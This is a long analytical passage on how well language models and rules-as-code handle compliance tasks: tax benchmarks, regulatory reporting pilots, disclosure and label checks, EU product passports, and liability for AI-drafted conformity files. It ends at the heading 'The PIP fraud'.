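Nils Holzenberger and colleagues' *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) introduced SARA, a dataset for testing language models on tax cases with known answers. It contains nine sections of US tax law, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases. Of these, 276 have yes-or-no answers and 100 require calculating how much tax somebody owes. The researchers also translated the law and the cases into Prolog by hand, and the Prolog version answers every question correctly.

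Early language models did badly. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) left out the 100 questions about amounts because GPT-3 handled such numbers poorly. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used those 100 questions to compare models alone with models joined to a Prolog solver. The combined system gives no answer if its program does not run.

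They also assign a dollar cost to each outcome. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overpaid. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the amount due, the cost is the statutory penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Other understatements cost nothing. Declining costs $270, the average American's expense for filing a return. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

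| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 encodes the law and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 encodes the facts, people encoded the law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| The same, with two runs that must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

In the two systems with hand-coded law, GPT-5 also received five similar cases that people had already translated. Requiring two runs to agree removed a third of the wrong answers but nearly doubled the cost, because the system declined to answer twice as often.

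That result depends on how the formula prices errors. Overstating the tax by $10,000 costs $10,000, while understating it by the same amount costs at most $2,000. This makes sense for a taxpayer, who owed the missing money anyway. For an insulin pump, the equivalent of an understatement is a false pass, which mainly harms patients. With a realistic price for that harm, the stricter system might well cost less.

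### Changed facts and changed rules

SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its answers in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this by changing the numbers in the cases and in the law. For questions about concepts, such as whether someone is a dependant, they only reworded the case. The table gives averages for the twelve models they tested.

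| Type of question | Model alone, original | Model alone, changed | With solver, original | With solver, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| Yes or no, with arithmetic | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Yes or no, concepts only | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

The models working alone lost 15 points on yes-or-no questions with arithmetic, which suggests that memorised answers had inflated their original scores. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the wrong amounts in many of the new questions were only 1% to 5% away from the right ones, which could make the questions harder even for a model that had never seen SARA. The solver also had an advantage, because it received a correct, updated encoding of the law each time.

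The models did about ten points better on questions about concepts without the solver. Translating a family's circumstances into one of a fixed set of logical terms can lose information the model would otherwise use. Many product requirements are more like these questions than like a tax calculation.

### Calculating a return and writing a program

SARA covers a small, simplified part of the law. TaxCalcBench gives a model 51 complete sets of fictional taxpayer information and requires it to calculate the whole return for each. Employees of Column Tax, which sells a tax engine, built the benchmark and verified the answers with that engine. In July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns entirely right. It got 81% of individual lines right, but one wrong line makes a return incorrect.

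Some mistakes were tiny. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates and got $2,789. The IRS requires taxpayers with less than $100,000 to use a printed table instead, which gives $2,792 for every income from $26,000 up to $26,050. Allowing an error of up to $5 on each line raised Gemini's score to 52%. Other mistakes concerned who qualifies for a credit and could cost a family far more.

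Newer models still make many errors when they calculate returns themselves. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, tested these models on a later edition that also includes state returns. They then had the same models turn the tax forms and instructions into a program, and ran the program on the returns.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
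| Model calculates each return | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| The same, with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Model writes a program in one attempt | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Model debugs the program | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Model repairs the program box by box | 100% | 85% | 72.5% |

Han and colleagues propose box-by-box repair. Each box on a tax form has its own function, much as Catala keeps code beside the legal paragraph it implements. The system compares every box with worked returns from OpenTaxSolver and has the model rewrite only the functions whose results differ. The older GPT-5.5 scored 95% with this method, compared with 37.5% with ordinary debugging. The two Claude models did better with ordinary debugging than with box-by-box repair.

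The accuracy is impressive because the final returns were new to the system and accountants had written them independently. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish that the program is right for every taxpayer. They describe a test set of 51 returns, but the percentages fit 50 returns for the models working alone and 40 for the programs, so the comparison is approximate. A perfect score on 40 returns is compatible with a true accuracy of about 91%.

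The 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed the income limit test. The worked returns used for repair can also contain errors. If a worked return includes a credit the taxpayer should not get, the repair step will change correct code until it grants the credit. Metamorphic tests could expose this fault because they don't rely on the worked returns.

### Chatbots and missing facts

In these benchmarks the model receives every fact it needs, but real taxpayers often do not know which facts matter. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, withholds some of the facts and provides a simulated taxpayer who answers only the question asked, so the model has to identify what is missing. Of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked field right, in 64% of returns, and Claude Fable 5.1 most often reached the right final outcome, in 82%.

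Journalists have found similar problems in ordinary chatbots. The New York Times tested Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on eight fictional taxpayers, and the chatbots misstated the refund or the tax owed by more than $2,000 on average, according to a reprint in The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026). The most advanced models did better when the reporters first sorted each fact under the right IRS document, which conventional tax software does through its interview.

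In March 2024, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested the chatbots in TurboTax and H&R Block. When he asked about a child at college in another state, H&R Block's chatbot wrongly said that the child had to file in both states, and TurboTax's gave irrelevant advice, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Why Businesses Shouldn’t Rely on AI-Powered Tax Prep Advice*. TurboTax's maker, Intuit, then changed how its chatbot searched for answers. The chatbot did better on a retest but still gave irrelevant information a quarter of the time, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper.

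Those chatbots are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the companies' response is still relevant. Both told the Post that they would assist users who were audited after following bad AI advice, which is useful but does not commit them to paying the tax or the penalty.

### Official guidance that simplifies the law

The IRS also offers automated advice. In its Interactive Tax Assistant, a taxpayer chooses a topic, answers a series of questions and receives an answer (Cauble, 2026). The tool can mislead people even without hallucination, because it may leave out parts of the law.

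In *Simplexity*, law professors Blank and Osofsky (2025) coined the term "simplexity" for a government's practice of explaining complex law as if it were simple, without pointing out the complexity or changing the law to remove it. In an earlier article (2023), they found that the Interactive Tax Assistant was sometimes consistent with tax law and sometimes simplified it in the taxpayer's favour. They also found that Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, answered some questions too narrowly.

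In *Exceptional Cases*, Cauble (2025) repeats one of their examples. A recent graduate at a large company asks the Interactive Tax Assistant whether the cost of an MBA would be deductible, and gets an overly favourable answer. Someone who enrols because of that answer may later owe unexpected tax, and people misled by such guidance have little chance of legal relief.

Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the trade-off in simplification does not always favour taxpayers and can treat different types of taxpayer unequally. A person wrongly steered away from a deduction pays too much and may never find out. People with a good accountant are more likely to hear about the exception, so the cost tends to fall on those who cannot afford one.

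In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2021) consider remedies that include warnings, references to the formal law, and new rules on when taxpayers may rely on official guidance. A warning is easy to add but is little help to someone who cannot read the formal law. Letting people rely on the guidance would protect them better, but the government would then have to honour its own mistakes or answer more cautiously.

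### Taxpayers who blamed the software

US courts have mostly held taxpayers responsible for what they enter into tax software. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), the taxpayers had used TurboTax and put losses from securities sales on a form meant for business income. The Tax Court found that no flaw in the program had caused their errors and upheld the penalty. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects "Geithner Defense"* (2010) reproduces the court's reasoning, which quotes an earlier ruling that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it".

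In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), Kurt Olsen also made an error when entering information in tax software, but the court disallowed the penalty. The opinion has no value as a precedent, and Marr argues in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* that it was wrong.

The two outcomes are easier to reconcile by looking at how careful the taxpayer was. In *Morales v. Commissioner* (2012), the U.S. Tax Court explained that the most important factor is generally the taxpayer's effort to work out the right tax. A later couple, the Busches, failed on this point after they overstated their mortgage interest by about $2 million and blamed a feature of the software. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest* reports that the court accepted that honest mistakes should not always lead to a penalty, but found that even a quick glance at the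 finished return would probably have revealed this one.

None of these decisions settles what should happen when a careful taxpayer enters the right facts and the software makes a mistake. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues write that individuals are responsible for software bugs too, but the decision they quote concerns the "misuse" of software. A taxpayer can spot an absurd mortgage figure but can hardly be expected to notice that a program has ignored an income limit. Mock and Shurtz argue in *The TurboTax Defense* that the courts missed an opportunity to clarify when relying on software is justified, and they want the Treasury to issue detailed guidelines.

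### What carries over to products

Metamorphic testing is the easiest method to transfer. A certifier can edit an insulin pump's file to say that its alarm woke 90 sleepers instead of 96. If nothing else changes, the checker's verdict must not improve. If the certifier deletes the only report on dosing accuracy, the checker must no longer pass the file. Such tests need no expert judgement of the whole file, so a certifier could run thousands of them whenever it changes the model. An expert still has to write the relations with care. For example, "louder is never worse" would be a bad test, because a louder alarm may help meet one requirement but break another on noise in hospital wards.

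Having a model write one program and using it for every case also suits the numerical limits in product standards. It suits open-ended requirements less well, and there are signs of this within tax law. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests models on research questions about US corporate tax and gives partial credit for incomplete answers. The best score was 88% on calculations but 71% on questions about disputes and about which rules and rulings apply. No model answered half of the questions completely correctly.

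Product certifiers also lack the worked examples that made the tax programs so accurate. Accountants can write a complete return for an imaginary family and agree on every line. Experts assessing an imaginary pump could agree on the voltage limit but might still disagree about whether the remaining risks are acceptable, so a repair loop would have no single correct answer to compare its output with. Real files cannot replace these examples because they are confidential and notified bodies' practices differ.

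The courts' reasoning applies only partly here. It is fair to expect a manufacturer to read its own file before signing the declaration of conformity, just as the Busches should have read their return. But a patient who wears the pump did not choose the software, enter the facts or see the file, and so had no chance to catch the error.

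## Evidence from financial compliance software and product labelling

Banks send the authorities large numbers of standard forms, and regulators and firms have spent years trying to automate this work. Regtech is software that helps firms or regulators with compliance. Most of it serves finance, although Li and Maiti (2025), in *Applying Large Language Model Analysis and Backend Web Services in Regulatory Technologies*, tried it on records from a cherry orchard and a honeybee apiary. The table lists three tasks that financial regtech performs.

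| Task | What the software compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening transactions | Customers and payments with lists of names and suspicious patterns | A criminal with a new name and ordinary-looking payments |
| Validating reports | Figures with one another and with a required format | A wrong figure that fits all the others |
| Checking disclosures | The text of a company's accounts with a list of what it must disclose | A complete statement that is untrue |

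Validating reports and checking disclosures most resemble reviewing an insulin pump's file. Screening is more like market surveillance, where an authority must pick out a few suspect products from many.

### Reporting rules as code in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises more than 50,000 British firms and receives 500,000 scheduled reports a year, according to its *Digital regulatory reporting*. Consultancies have estimated that all such reporting in the UK costs firms £1.5 billion to £4 billion a year. Part of this cost comes from duplicated effort, because each firm reads the same instructions, interprets them and programs its own systems to follow them.

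In 2018 and 2019, the FCA and the Bank of England tested an alternative with seven banks. The regulator would publish its reporting instructions once, as code, and computers would run that code on each firm's data. For the first pilot, experts and programmers translated two rules into JavaScript:

- No more than 15% of the mortgages a lender sold could exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income.
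- A bank's highest-quality capital had to equal at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk.

The prototype sent the code to simulated banks and ran it on test data. The data stayed with the banks, and the regulator received only the result of each check.

These two regulations are closer to arithmetic than most, but the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* found that many instructions intended to be unambiguous were not detailed enough to translate into code, so a person had to add assumptions. To code a limit based on income, for instance, a programmer has to know whether a yearly bonus counts and how to treat joint borrowers. The pilot team sorted such problems into four kinds. A definition may be too broad, be too narrow, use undefined terms, or require information the firm does not have.

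The team also noted that some rules depend on a firm's circumstances, so one interpretation may not suit every firm. It did not settle who would be responsible for mistakes in code written by a central body.

The second pilot examined the business case. According to the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, a large firm spent an average of £450,000 a year producing mortgage reports and another £700,000 adapting to changes in them, not counting technology. The project team estimated that the new system would cut a large firm's reporting costs by 30–40%. A shared platform would cost £5.3 million to set up and £3 million a year to run.

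On these figures, the platform's running costs alone would use up the savings of seven to nine large firms. Setting it up, connecting each firm and writing the code would cost extra. The figures come from limited surveys, but they fit the team's conclusion that a system for mortgage reports alone was unlikely to be viable. The team expected firms to benefit sooner if the system also covered two other areas of reporting.

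The team also found no existing product for writing rules as code that met all its requirements. It wanted an open format that worked with any technology and that a lawyer or compliance officer could compare with the original rule. Its work on definitions was more promising. In six weeks, the team built a data model that could describe ten mortgage reports with 160 definitions instead of 860, although no firm had yet used the model for live reporting.

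### From executable rules to fewer reports

The FCA and the Bank of England then changed direction. They commissioned a review from PA Consulting, which advised them to keep watching the available tools before committing to one for executable rules, and meanwhile to build a dictionary of precise definitions for the rulebook's terms. The two regulators worked separately on data collection in the first half of 2020, and the FCA's next phase focused on standardising data.

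The Bank of England's *Transforming data collection from the UK financial sector*, its plan for 2021 onwards, explains some of the reluctance about code. Participants in its review disagreed about what "instructions as code" meant. Some firms wanted programs that would produce their reports automatically, while others wanted only instructions as precise as code, which people would still translate for their own systems. Firms also valued interpreting the instructions because it let them check whether the data requested suited the regulator's purpose. Some Bank staff feared that firms would lose responsibility for their data without this step.

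The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the regulators later found they could not write a standalone set of instructions for even one quarterly return, Form DQ.

Regulators may still write reporting instructions as code. In 2024 the FCA was exploring an automated version of the legal obligations in its Handbook, which might eventually include these instructions. But regulators have also turned to simpler ways of saving money, such as abolishing unneeded reports, which is cheaper than automating them. The Bank of England's *How are we improving data collection?* describes Future Banking Data, a project launched in spring 2025 to cut reporting costs and improve the data. The project removed some reporting templates in December 2025, and in February 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed further reforms, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA seeks views on proposed reforms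 to banking regulatory data* (2026).

The prototype showed that a computer could apply the two rules to tidy test data. Agreeing on definitions, finding the data in old systems and paying for the change were harder. Product certifiers would face similar obstacles. A program could easily check whether an insulin pump's alarm woke 95 of 100 sleepers, but only if every manufacturer defined "woken" in the same way and recorded the result in a form the program could read.

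### Figures that add up

In a structured filing, the company tags each figure so that a program can tell revenue from debt. XBRL, a format the Bank of England uses, works this way. Software can then check that all required figures are present, totals add up, and a figure is the same wherever it appears.

If a bank reports £40 million of home loans, £60 million of commercial property loans and a total of £110 million, a program will catch the mistake immediately. But if an employee tags £10 million of commercial property loans as home loans, the filing will pass because every tag is valid and the total is correct. Someone has to look at the loans themselves to find this error.

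Checking that a reported figure is plausible is a stronger test than checking that it is consistent, but it still doesn't show that the figure is true. Firms asked the regulators for tools to check both before they submit a report. In the Bank of England and FCA's *Transforming Data Collection* (2024), the Bank agreed to investigate a consistency checker but said that assessing plausibility before submission was impossible, because it depends on economic conditions and movements in the wider market. For example, a halving of one bank's mortgage lending in three months looks like a mistake unless every other bank's lending has halved too, and a single bank can't see the other banks' reports.

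A notified body could use the same advantage. If ten manufacturers report dosing errors of about 5% and an eleventh reports 0.1% for a similar pump, the eleventh file may deserve a closer look even if it is internally consistent. The pump may also be more accurate, so the comparison is a reason to request the raw measurements, not to refuse the certificate.

Consistency checks can also hide errors. The Bank of England heard that large firms struggled to make the same figure agree across different reports, and users of the data sometimes wondered which version to trust. Participants thought it best to correct data once, early in the process. But repairing an old source system often cost more than a single report justified, so firms also applied fixes to the finished report. The report may then pass a consistency check while the source is still wrong. Similarly, a manufacturer whose label and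 test report disagree can edit whichever document is easier to change.

### Screening without an answer key

Banks look for money laundering with software that checks customers' names against lists and their payments against known patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting threshold. When the software finds a match, it raises an alert. An analyst then either closes the alert or reports the customer to the authorities.

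If a bank counts every closed alert as a false alarm, an analyst who wrongly closes a real case makes the software look less accurate than it is. Because laundering is rare, most alerts can be false even if the software seldom flags a legitimate payment, just as most flags were wrong when few products broke a rule.

Misses are harder to measure, since nobody normally investigates a payment that raised no alert. A bank that halves its alerts saves its analysts a lot of work, but it can't tell from this whether it has removed false alarms or real cases. It could investigate a random sample of payments without alerts, or plant invented laundering schemes in test data, but these show only whether the software recognises methods somebody has already thought of.

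Screening for export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and knowledge with military uses, has a similar problem with its answer key. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether British research projects fell under such controls. They collected 50 project descriptions, and one compliance officer at the University of Liverpool supplied the correct answers.

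GPT-4o answered correctly about 73% of the time, whether or not the researchers gave it the official list of controlled items. Rewording the question changed its accuracy by up to seven percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test on 43 projects, so that difference would be only three projects.

The list had a clearer effect on how Llama 3.3 answered. The model answered "maybe" for 55% of the projects without the list and 8% with it. Alotaibi and colleagues regard this as better calibration, but they found no clear improvement in classification across the different wordings. A certifier should therefore not treat a fall in "undetermined" results as progress until it has checked whether the new definite answers are right. The test compared the models' answers with only one officer's judgement, so it can't show how many of the models' apparent errors another expert would have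 accepted.

### Disclosures and their context

Accounting rules require companies to disclose certain facts, such as significant lawsuits against them. For each requirement, an auditor finds the relevant passage in the accounts and decides whether it is sufficient. Li and Maiti discuss a study that compared language models on this task. It concluded that the models could help auditors even without expensive proprietary software, but that they had difficulty with languages other than English. Li and Maiti object that, because the study fixed its requirements in advance, a conventional machine-learning method might have been more accurate.

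How a tool divides up a document can matter as much as the choice of model. *Enhancing Legal Compliance and Regulation Analysis with Large Language Models* (Hassani, 2024) used language models to check data processing agreements, which the GDPR requires when one organisation handles personal data for another. The table compares the models' accuracy when given single sentences and when given whole paragraphs.

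| Model | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 63% |
| Mixtral | 33% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 81% |

A checker can't use a sentence such as "It shall delete them on request" without the text that shows what "it" and "them" refer to. These are early results from old models, but a tool that splits a manufacturer's file into small pieces can still lose that information.

Giving a model more context doesn't help if the document omits relevant facts. A company can describe one lawsuit in the correct form and omit a larger one, and a model that reads only the accounts will mark the requirement as met. An auditor can ask the company's lawyers or search court records. Likewise, a contract may include the required promise to delete personal data even if nobody ever deletes the data.

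### Complete labels and true labels

Labels make the difference between form and substance easy to see, because a label can carry every required statement and still be false.

| Label | Check that it is complete | Check that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Food label | Find the required statements on the package | Analyse the food and trace its ingredients |
| App privacy label | Confirm that the developer answered every question | Run the app and record what data it sends |
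| Battery passport | Confirm that every required field has a value | Analyse the battery's materials |

A camera and a language model can do much of the first check on a jar of jam, including whether the label shows the sugar content in the right place, but they can't measure what is in the jar. If the label gives 40 g of sugar per 100 g and the jam contains 60 g, it takes a laboratory test to find the error. A laboratory may not be able to tell where the strawberries grew, so an inspector may also need the supplier's records.

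App privacy labels summarize, in app stores, what data an app collects and why. Developers supply this information to Apple and Google. Suppose a developer declares on the label that a running app doesn't collect the user's location. A model could compare the label with the developer's privacy policy, but the same person may have written both, so their agreement proves little. A tester can instead install the app on a phone, go for a run, and search the data it transmits for coordinates. Researchers can also examine an app's code, and Hassani cites several studies that link privacy policies to code.

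These methods give stronger evidence against a label than for it. If the phone sends the developer coordinates that the label doesn't declare, the label is wrong. If it sends none, the app may still send them after an update, or only for paying users. Code can include a function that never runs, and neither method shows what the company does with the data it receives. A cautious developer can also declare every type of data, whether or not the app collects it. No test will then find an undeclared practice, but the label no longer helps anyone choose between apps.

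### Food-safety rules in Ottawa

A checker has to find the relevant rules before it can apply them, and food law is long. The international food code, the Codex Alimentarius, contains 237 standards for particular foods, 87 guidelines and 57 codes of practice, and each country adds its own rules. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) studied this problem at the University of Ottawa in *An Empirical Study on LLM-based Classification of Requirements-related Provisions*. Their industrial partner, Stratosfy, makes temperature monitors for refrigerators in restaurants and supermarkets, and its customers wanted help showing that they comply.

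Only about a quarter of the paragraphs the researchers examined in Canada's main food-safety regulations contained something relevant to software, such as a temperature, a time limit or information that a label must carry. They had GPT-4o find and classify these passages, either after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) or with a few examples in its instructions. The table converts the average scores into approximate counts per 100 correct classifications the model should have made.

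| Method | Found | Missed | Wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87 | 13 | 11 |
| A few examples in the instructions | 97 | 3 | 52 |

Fine-tuning looks better if both kinds of error are equally serious. For a certifier, the second method may be better as a first step, because a person can discard 52 unnecessary results but may never learn of 13 missing ones. The models performed about as well on American provisions as on Canadian ones, although all their training examples were Canadian.

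In *From Law to Gherkin*, the same researchers (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) then had models turn provisions into tests written in Gherkin, a format for describing software behaviour in nearly ordinary English. Each test states a situation ("given"), an event ("when") and the required result ("then"). For example, given a dried whole egg product, when a laboratory analyses it, then it must contain no more than 5% water.

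Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 each wrote specifications for 30 provisions. Ten students with software testing experience rated the results, two per specification, giving 120 ratings on each criterion. The share of ratings in the top two of five categories was 94.2% for completeness and 91.7% for time saved, which the students estimated themselves. But students rated the specification fully complete in only 75% of cases and thought something was missing in the rest.

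Their written comments are more informative than the scores. Of 105 comments, 64 pointed out a possible problem. Sixteen concerned content with no basis in the law, 13 concerned missing clauses, and 8 concerned entire requirements the model had left out.

One provision covers packaged food made wholly abroad. If the label shows the name and address of the responsible business in Canada, the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, must come before them. The words are unnecessary if the label shows the food's geographic origin in the prescribed way. The model instead wrote that the label must show the Canadian business's details whenever it does not show the origin, and it left out "Imported by" altogether. Three invented jars of foreign jam, none of which shows its origin, illustrate the effect:

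| Jar | Label | Under the provision | Under the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Imported by" in both languages, then the business's name and address | Pass | Pass |
| B | The name and address alone | Fail | Pass |
| C | No Canadian business | Does not apply | Fail |

The model wrongly passes jar B because of the omission, and it wrongly flags jar C because it added a duty that this provision doesn't contain. A test set of only jars like A would have revealed neither mistake.

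Under another provision, inspectors must determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model wrote a test in which the system displays a warning and does not record the measurement if the liquid is at any other temperature. Two students noticed that the warning was not in the law, and one pointed out that calculating the volume at 20 °C would be more practical.

Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious problem, because a product can pass every test and still violate the missing rule. The students were not food lawyers, so they may have missed some legal errors. The researchers corrected the import specification after the students' comments, and the new version checks for the missing words. Like the first version, it relies on somebody having correctly stated where the jam was made.

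### Eight hundred passports and assessments

Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, tested how much the form of a legal document affects a model's ability to write it. They chose two documents required by EU law, one specified much more precisely than the other.

A digital product passport is an electronic record that a buyer or recycler can open through a code on the product, such as a QR code. A battery's passport must cover topics including materials, hazardous substances and carbon footprint. The researchers used the materials section, for which an industry association has published a detailed template. A data protection impact assessment is an organisation's analysis of how its use of personal data could harm people. The GDPR lists four things the assessment must contain but prescribes no format.

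Bücheler and colleagues wrote four prompts for each document. All four contained the same facts about the battery or the planned use of data, and all asked for an answer in JSON, a common data format. They differed in the guidance they added:

| Prompt | Battery passport | Data protection assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low context | Name of the template, with the model deciding which fields it needs | No list of sections, so the model decides |
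| Baseline | Text of the battery law | Text of the GDPR's four requirements, with one section for each |
| Medium context | Rules for extracting data and a list of mandatory data | Plain-language summary of the four requirements |
| High context | Annotated law, the full template and technical background | The four sections divided into 21 required items |

Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba) answered each prompt 20 times, which produced 400 passports and 400 assessments. The researchers compared the answers with reference documents to check whether they contained the required information, and measured how consistently each field appeared across repeated runs. They also ran three increasingly strict technical tests on the passports.

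The passports contained nearly all the required information. With the baseline prompt, all five models had perfect scores for completeness, and most scores stayed perfect with the other prompts. The technical results were much worse:

| Test | Passports that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The file is valid JSON | 329 | 82.2% |
| It also follows the required schema | 253 | 63.2% |
| It also passes every structural and consistency check | 13 | 3.2% |

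A schema formally describes which fields a file may contain and how they fit together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced nine of the 13 fully valid passports, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced the other four. Common faults included properties that the standard does not allow and elements that contradicted one another. A person could find every required fact in such a passport, but another company's software might reject it.

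Fewer passports followed the schema as the prompts gave more guidance. The share was 98% with the baseline prompt, 90% with low context, 60% with medium context and 5% with high context, which included the complete template. Bücheler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The models may have reproduced more of the template when given more context, which would have created more opportunities for structural mistakes.

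The success rate also depends heavily on the test. Bücheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which models generated the same type of file without errors 62% to 79% of the time. Their own rate for following the schema falls within that range, but the relevant figure for a buyer who needs fully valid files is the 3.2%. Conventional software could avoid many of these faults by putting the values the model extracts into the template and running the validator.

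The assessments, by contrast, had no official schema to violate, but the same model often included different fields in different runs. A consistency score of 1 means that every field appeared in all 20 runs.

| Model | Baseline prompt | High context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.49 | 0.78 |

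Here, the detailed guidance in the high-context prompt gave every model except Qwen its most consistent results and generally made the assessments more complete. But the most consistent model did not produce the most complete assessments. Claude and Ministral included the most required information, although the structure of their assessments varied a good deal between runs.

The models always listed the risks they had identified and the technical safeguards, but on average they included the mechanisms for ensuring compliance less than half the time. Some also left out how long the organisation would keep the data or what risk would remain after the safeguards. Omitting the remaining risk is particularly bad because, if that risk is high, the GDPR requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. A reader of the incomplete assessment might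 not realise that this duty applies.

Bücheler and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small number of theoretical cases instead of real company documents. Their completeness scores also measure whether information is present, not whether it is true of any battery or adequate for the people whose data is at stake. A battery passport that lists the wrong amount of cobalt could be complete and pass the validator.

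They suggest that the EU formalise what such documents should look like. This makes sense for battery passports, because companies need to exchange the data and a program can check the structure. A fixed template for data protection assessments would make a missing section easy to spot. But an organisation could still write "low risk" in the template without analysing anything, so a reviewer would have to ask how it reached that conclusion.

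## Who is liable when a certifier errs

An error in a file that looks complete can let a dangerous product onto the market, and someone then has to pay for the harm. At the Lisbon conference in May 2026, an audience member asked the panel who is legally responsible when the error is an AI's. In the example, a manufacturer uses AI to write its conformity assessment documents, the notified body misses an error in them, and the device gets its CE marking and then causes harm.

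Suppose the device is the insulin pump, and the manufacturer has recently changed its tubing. A language model drafts the technical documentation and writes that the laboratory tested dosing with the new tubing, although the laboratory used the old tubing. The new tubing lets too much insulin through, and a patient suffers lasting brain damage from low blood sugar.

### The panel's answer

Al-Faruque reports that all three panellists held people responsible. Vollebregt said that a human had decided what went into the submission and was therefore responsible, "basically as it always was". Fischer agreed and added that AI is no excuse for laziness. Patten cited Article 10 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires the manufacturer to confirm that its documentation is accurate.

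They are right about the model, which owns nothing and cannot pay compensation. But the file and the review each contained an error, and the panel mostly dealt with the one in the file. Fischer and Patten work for notified bodies, which benefit if responsibility stops with the manufacturer. A court would consider separately whether the notified body had been negligent. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, the patient may need to seek compensation from the notified body instead.

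The table shows roughly how the patient's claim would work against each party in Europe.

| Party | What the patient must prove | Main defences | What a contract can shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The pump was defective and the defect injured her | The pump was safe, or nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | Costs between companies, but not its liability to her |
| Notified body | It was negligent, and proper care would have kept the pump off the market | Nothing in its possession suggested a problem | The manufacturer's claims, but not hers |
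| Supplier of the AI tool | The tool was defective or the supplier negligent, and this led to her injury | The tool worked as described, and a person made the decision | Much of what its customers could claim |
| Regulator | It breached a duty that it owed to her | The law left the matter to its judgement, or someone else can pay | Nothing |

### The manufacturer

The manufacturer is the easiest party to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers software and AI, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy explains. The patient has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Her claim therefore doesn't depend on whether a model or an engineer wrote the false sentence.

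The defect is in the pump, not in the false sentence in its file. If the new tubing had worked perfectly, the file would still be wrong, but nobody would have an injury to claim for. Even a flawless file and a valid certificate would not protect the manufacturer if the pump gave the wrong dose.

The file matters more as evidence. A patient who knows nothing about tubing can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and the court can require them in an understandable form. The court must presume that the pump was defective if the manufacturer withholds the documents, or if the patient shows that the pump violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these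 presumptions, for example with a proper test of the new tubing.

One defence is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would probably fail here, because an ordinary dosing test would have revealed the defect. Countries may also restrict the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, notes that Finland excludes it and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

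The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in the original text. Pumps on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, which also imposes liability without fault but lacks the new presumptions.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were behind schedule in late summer:

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Countries |
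|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of the countries with drafts, and Reed Smith expected their parliaments to act in the autumn. Northern Ireland must implement the directive too, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, the patient would have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

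### The PIP fraud

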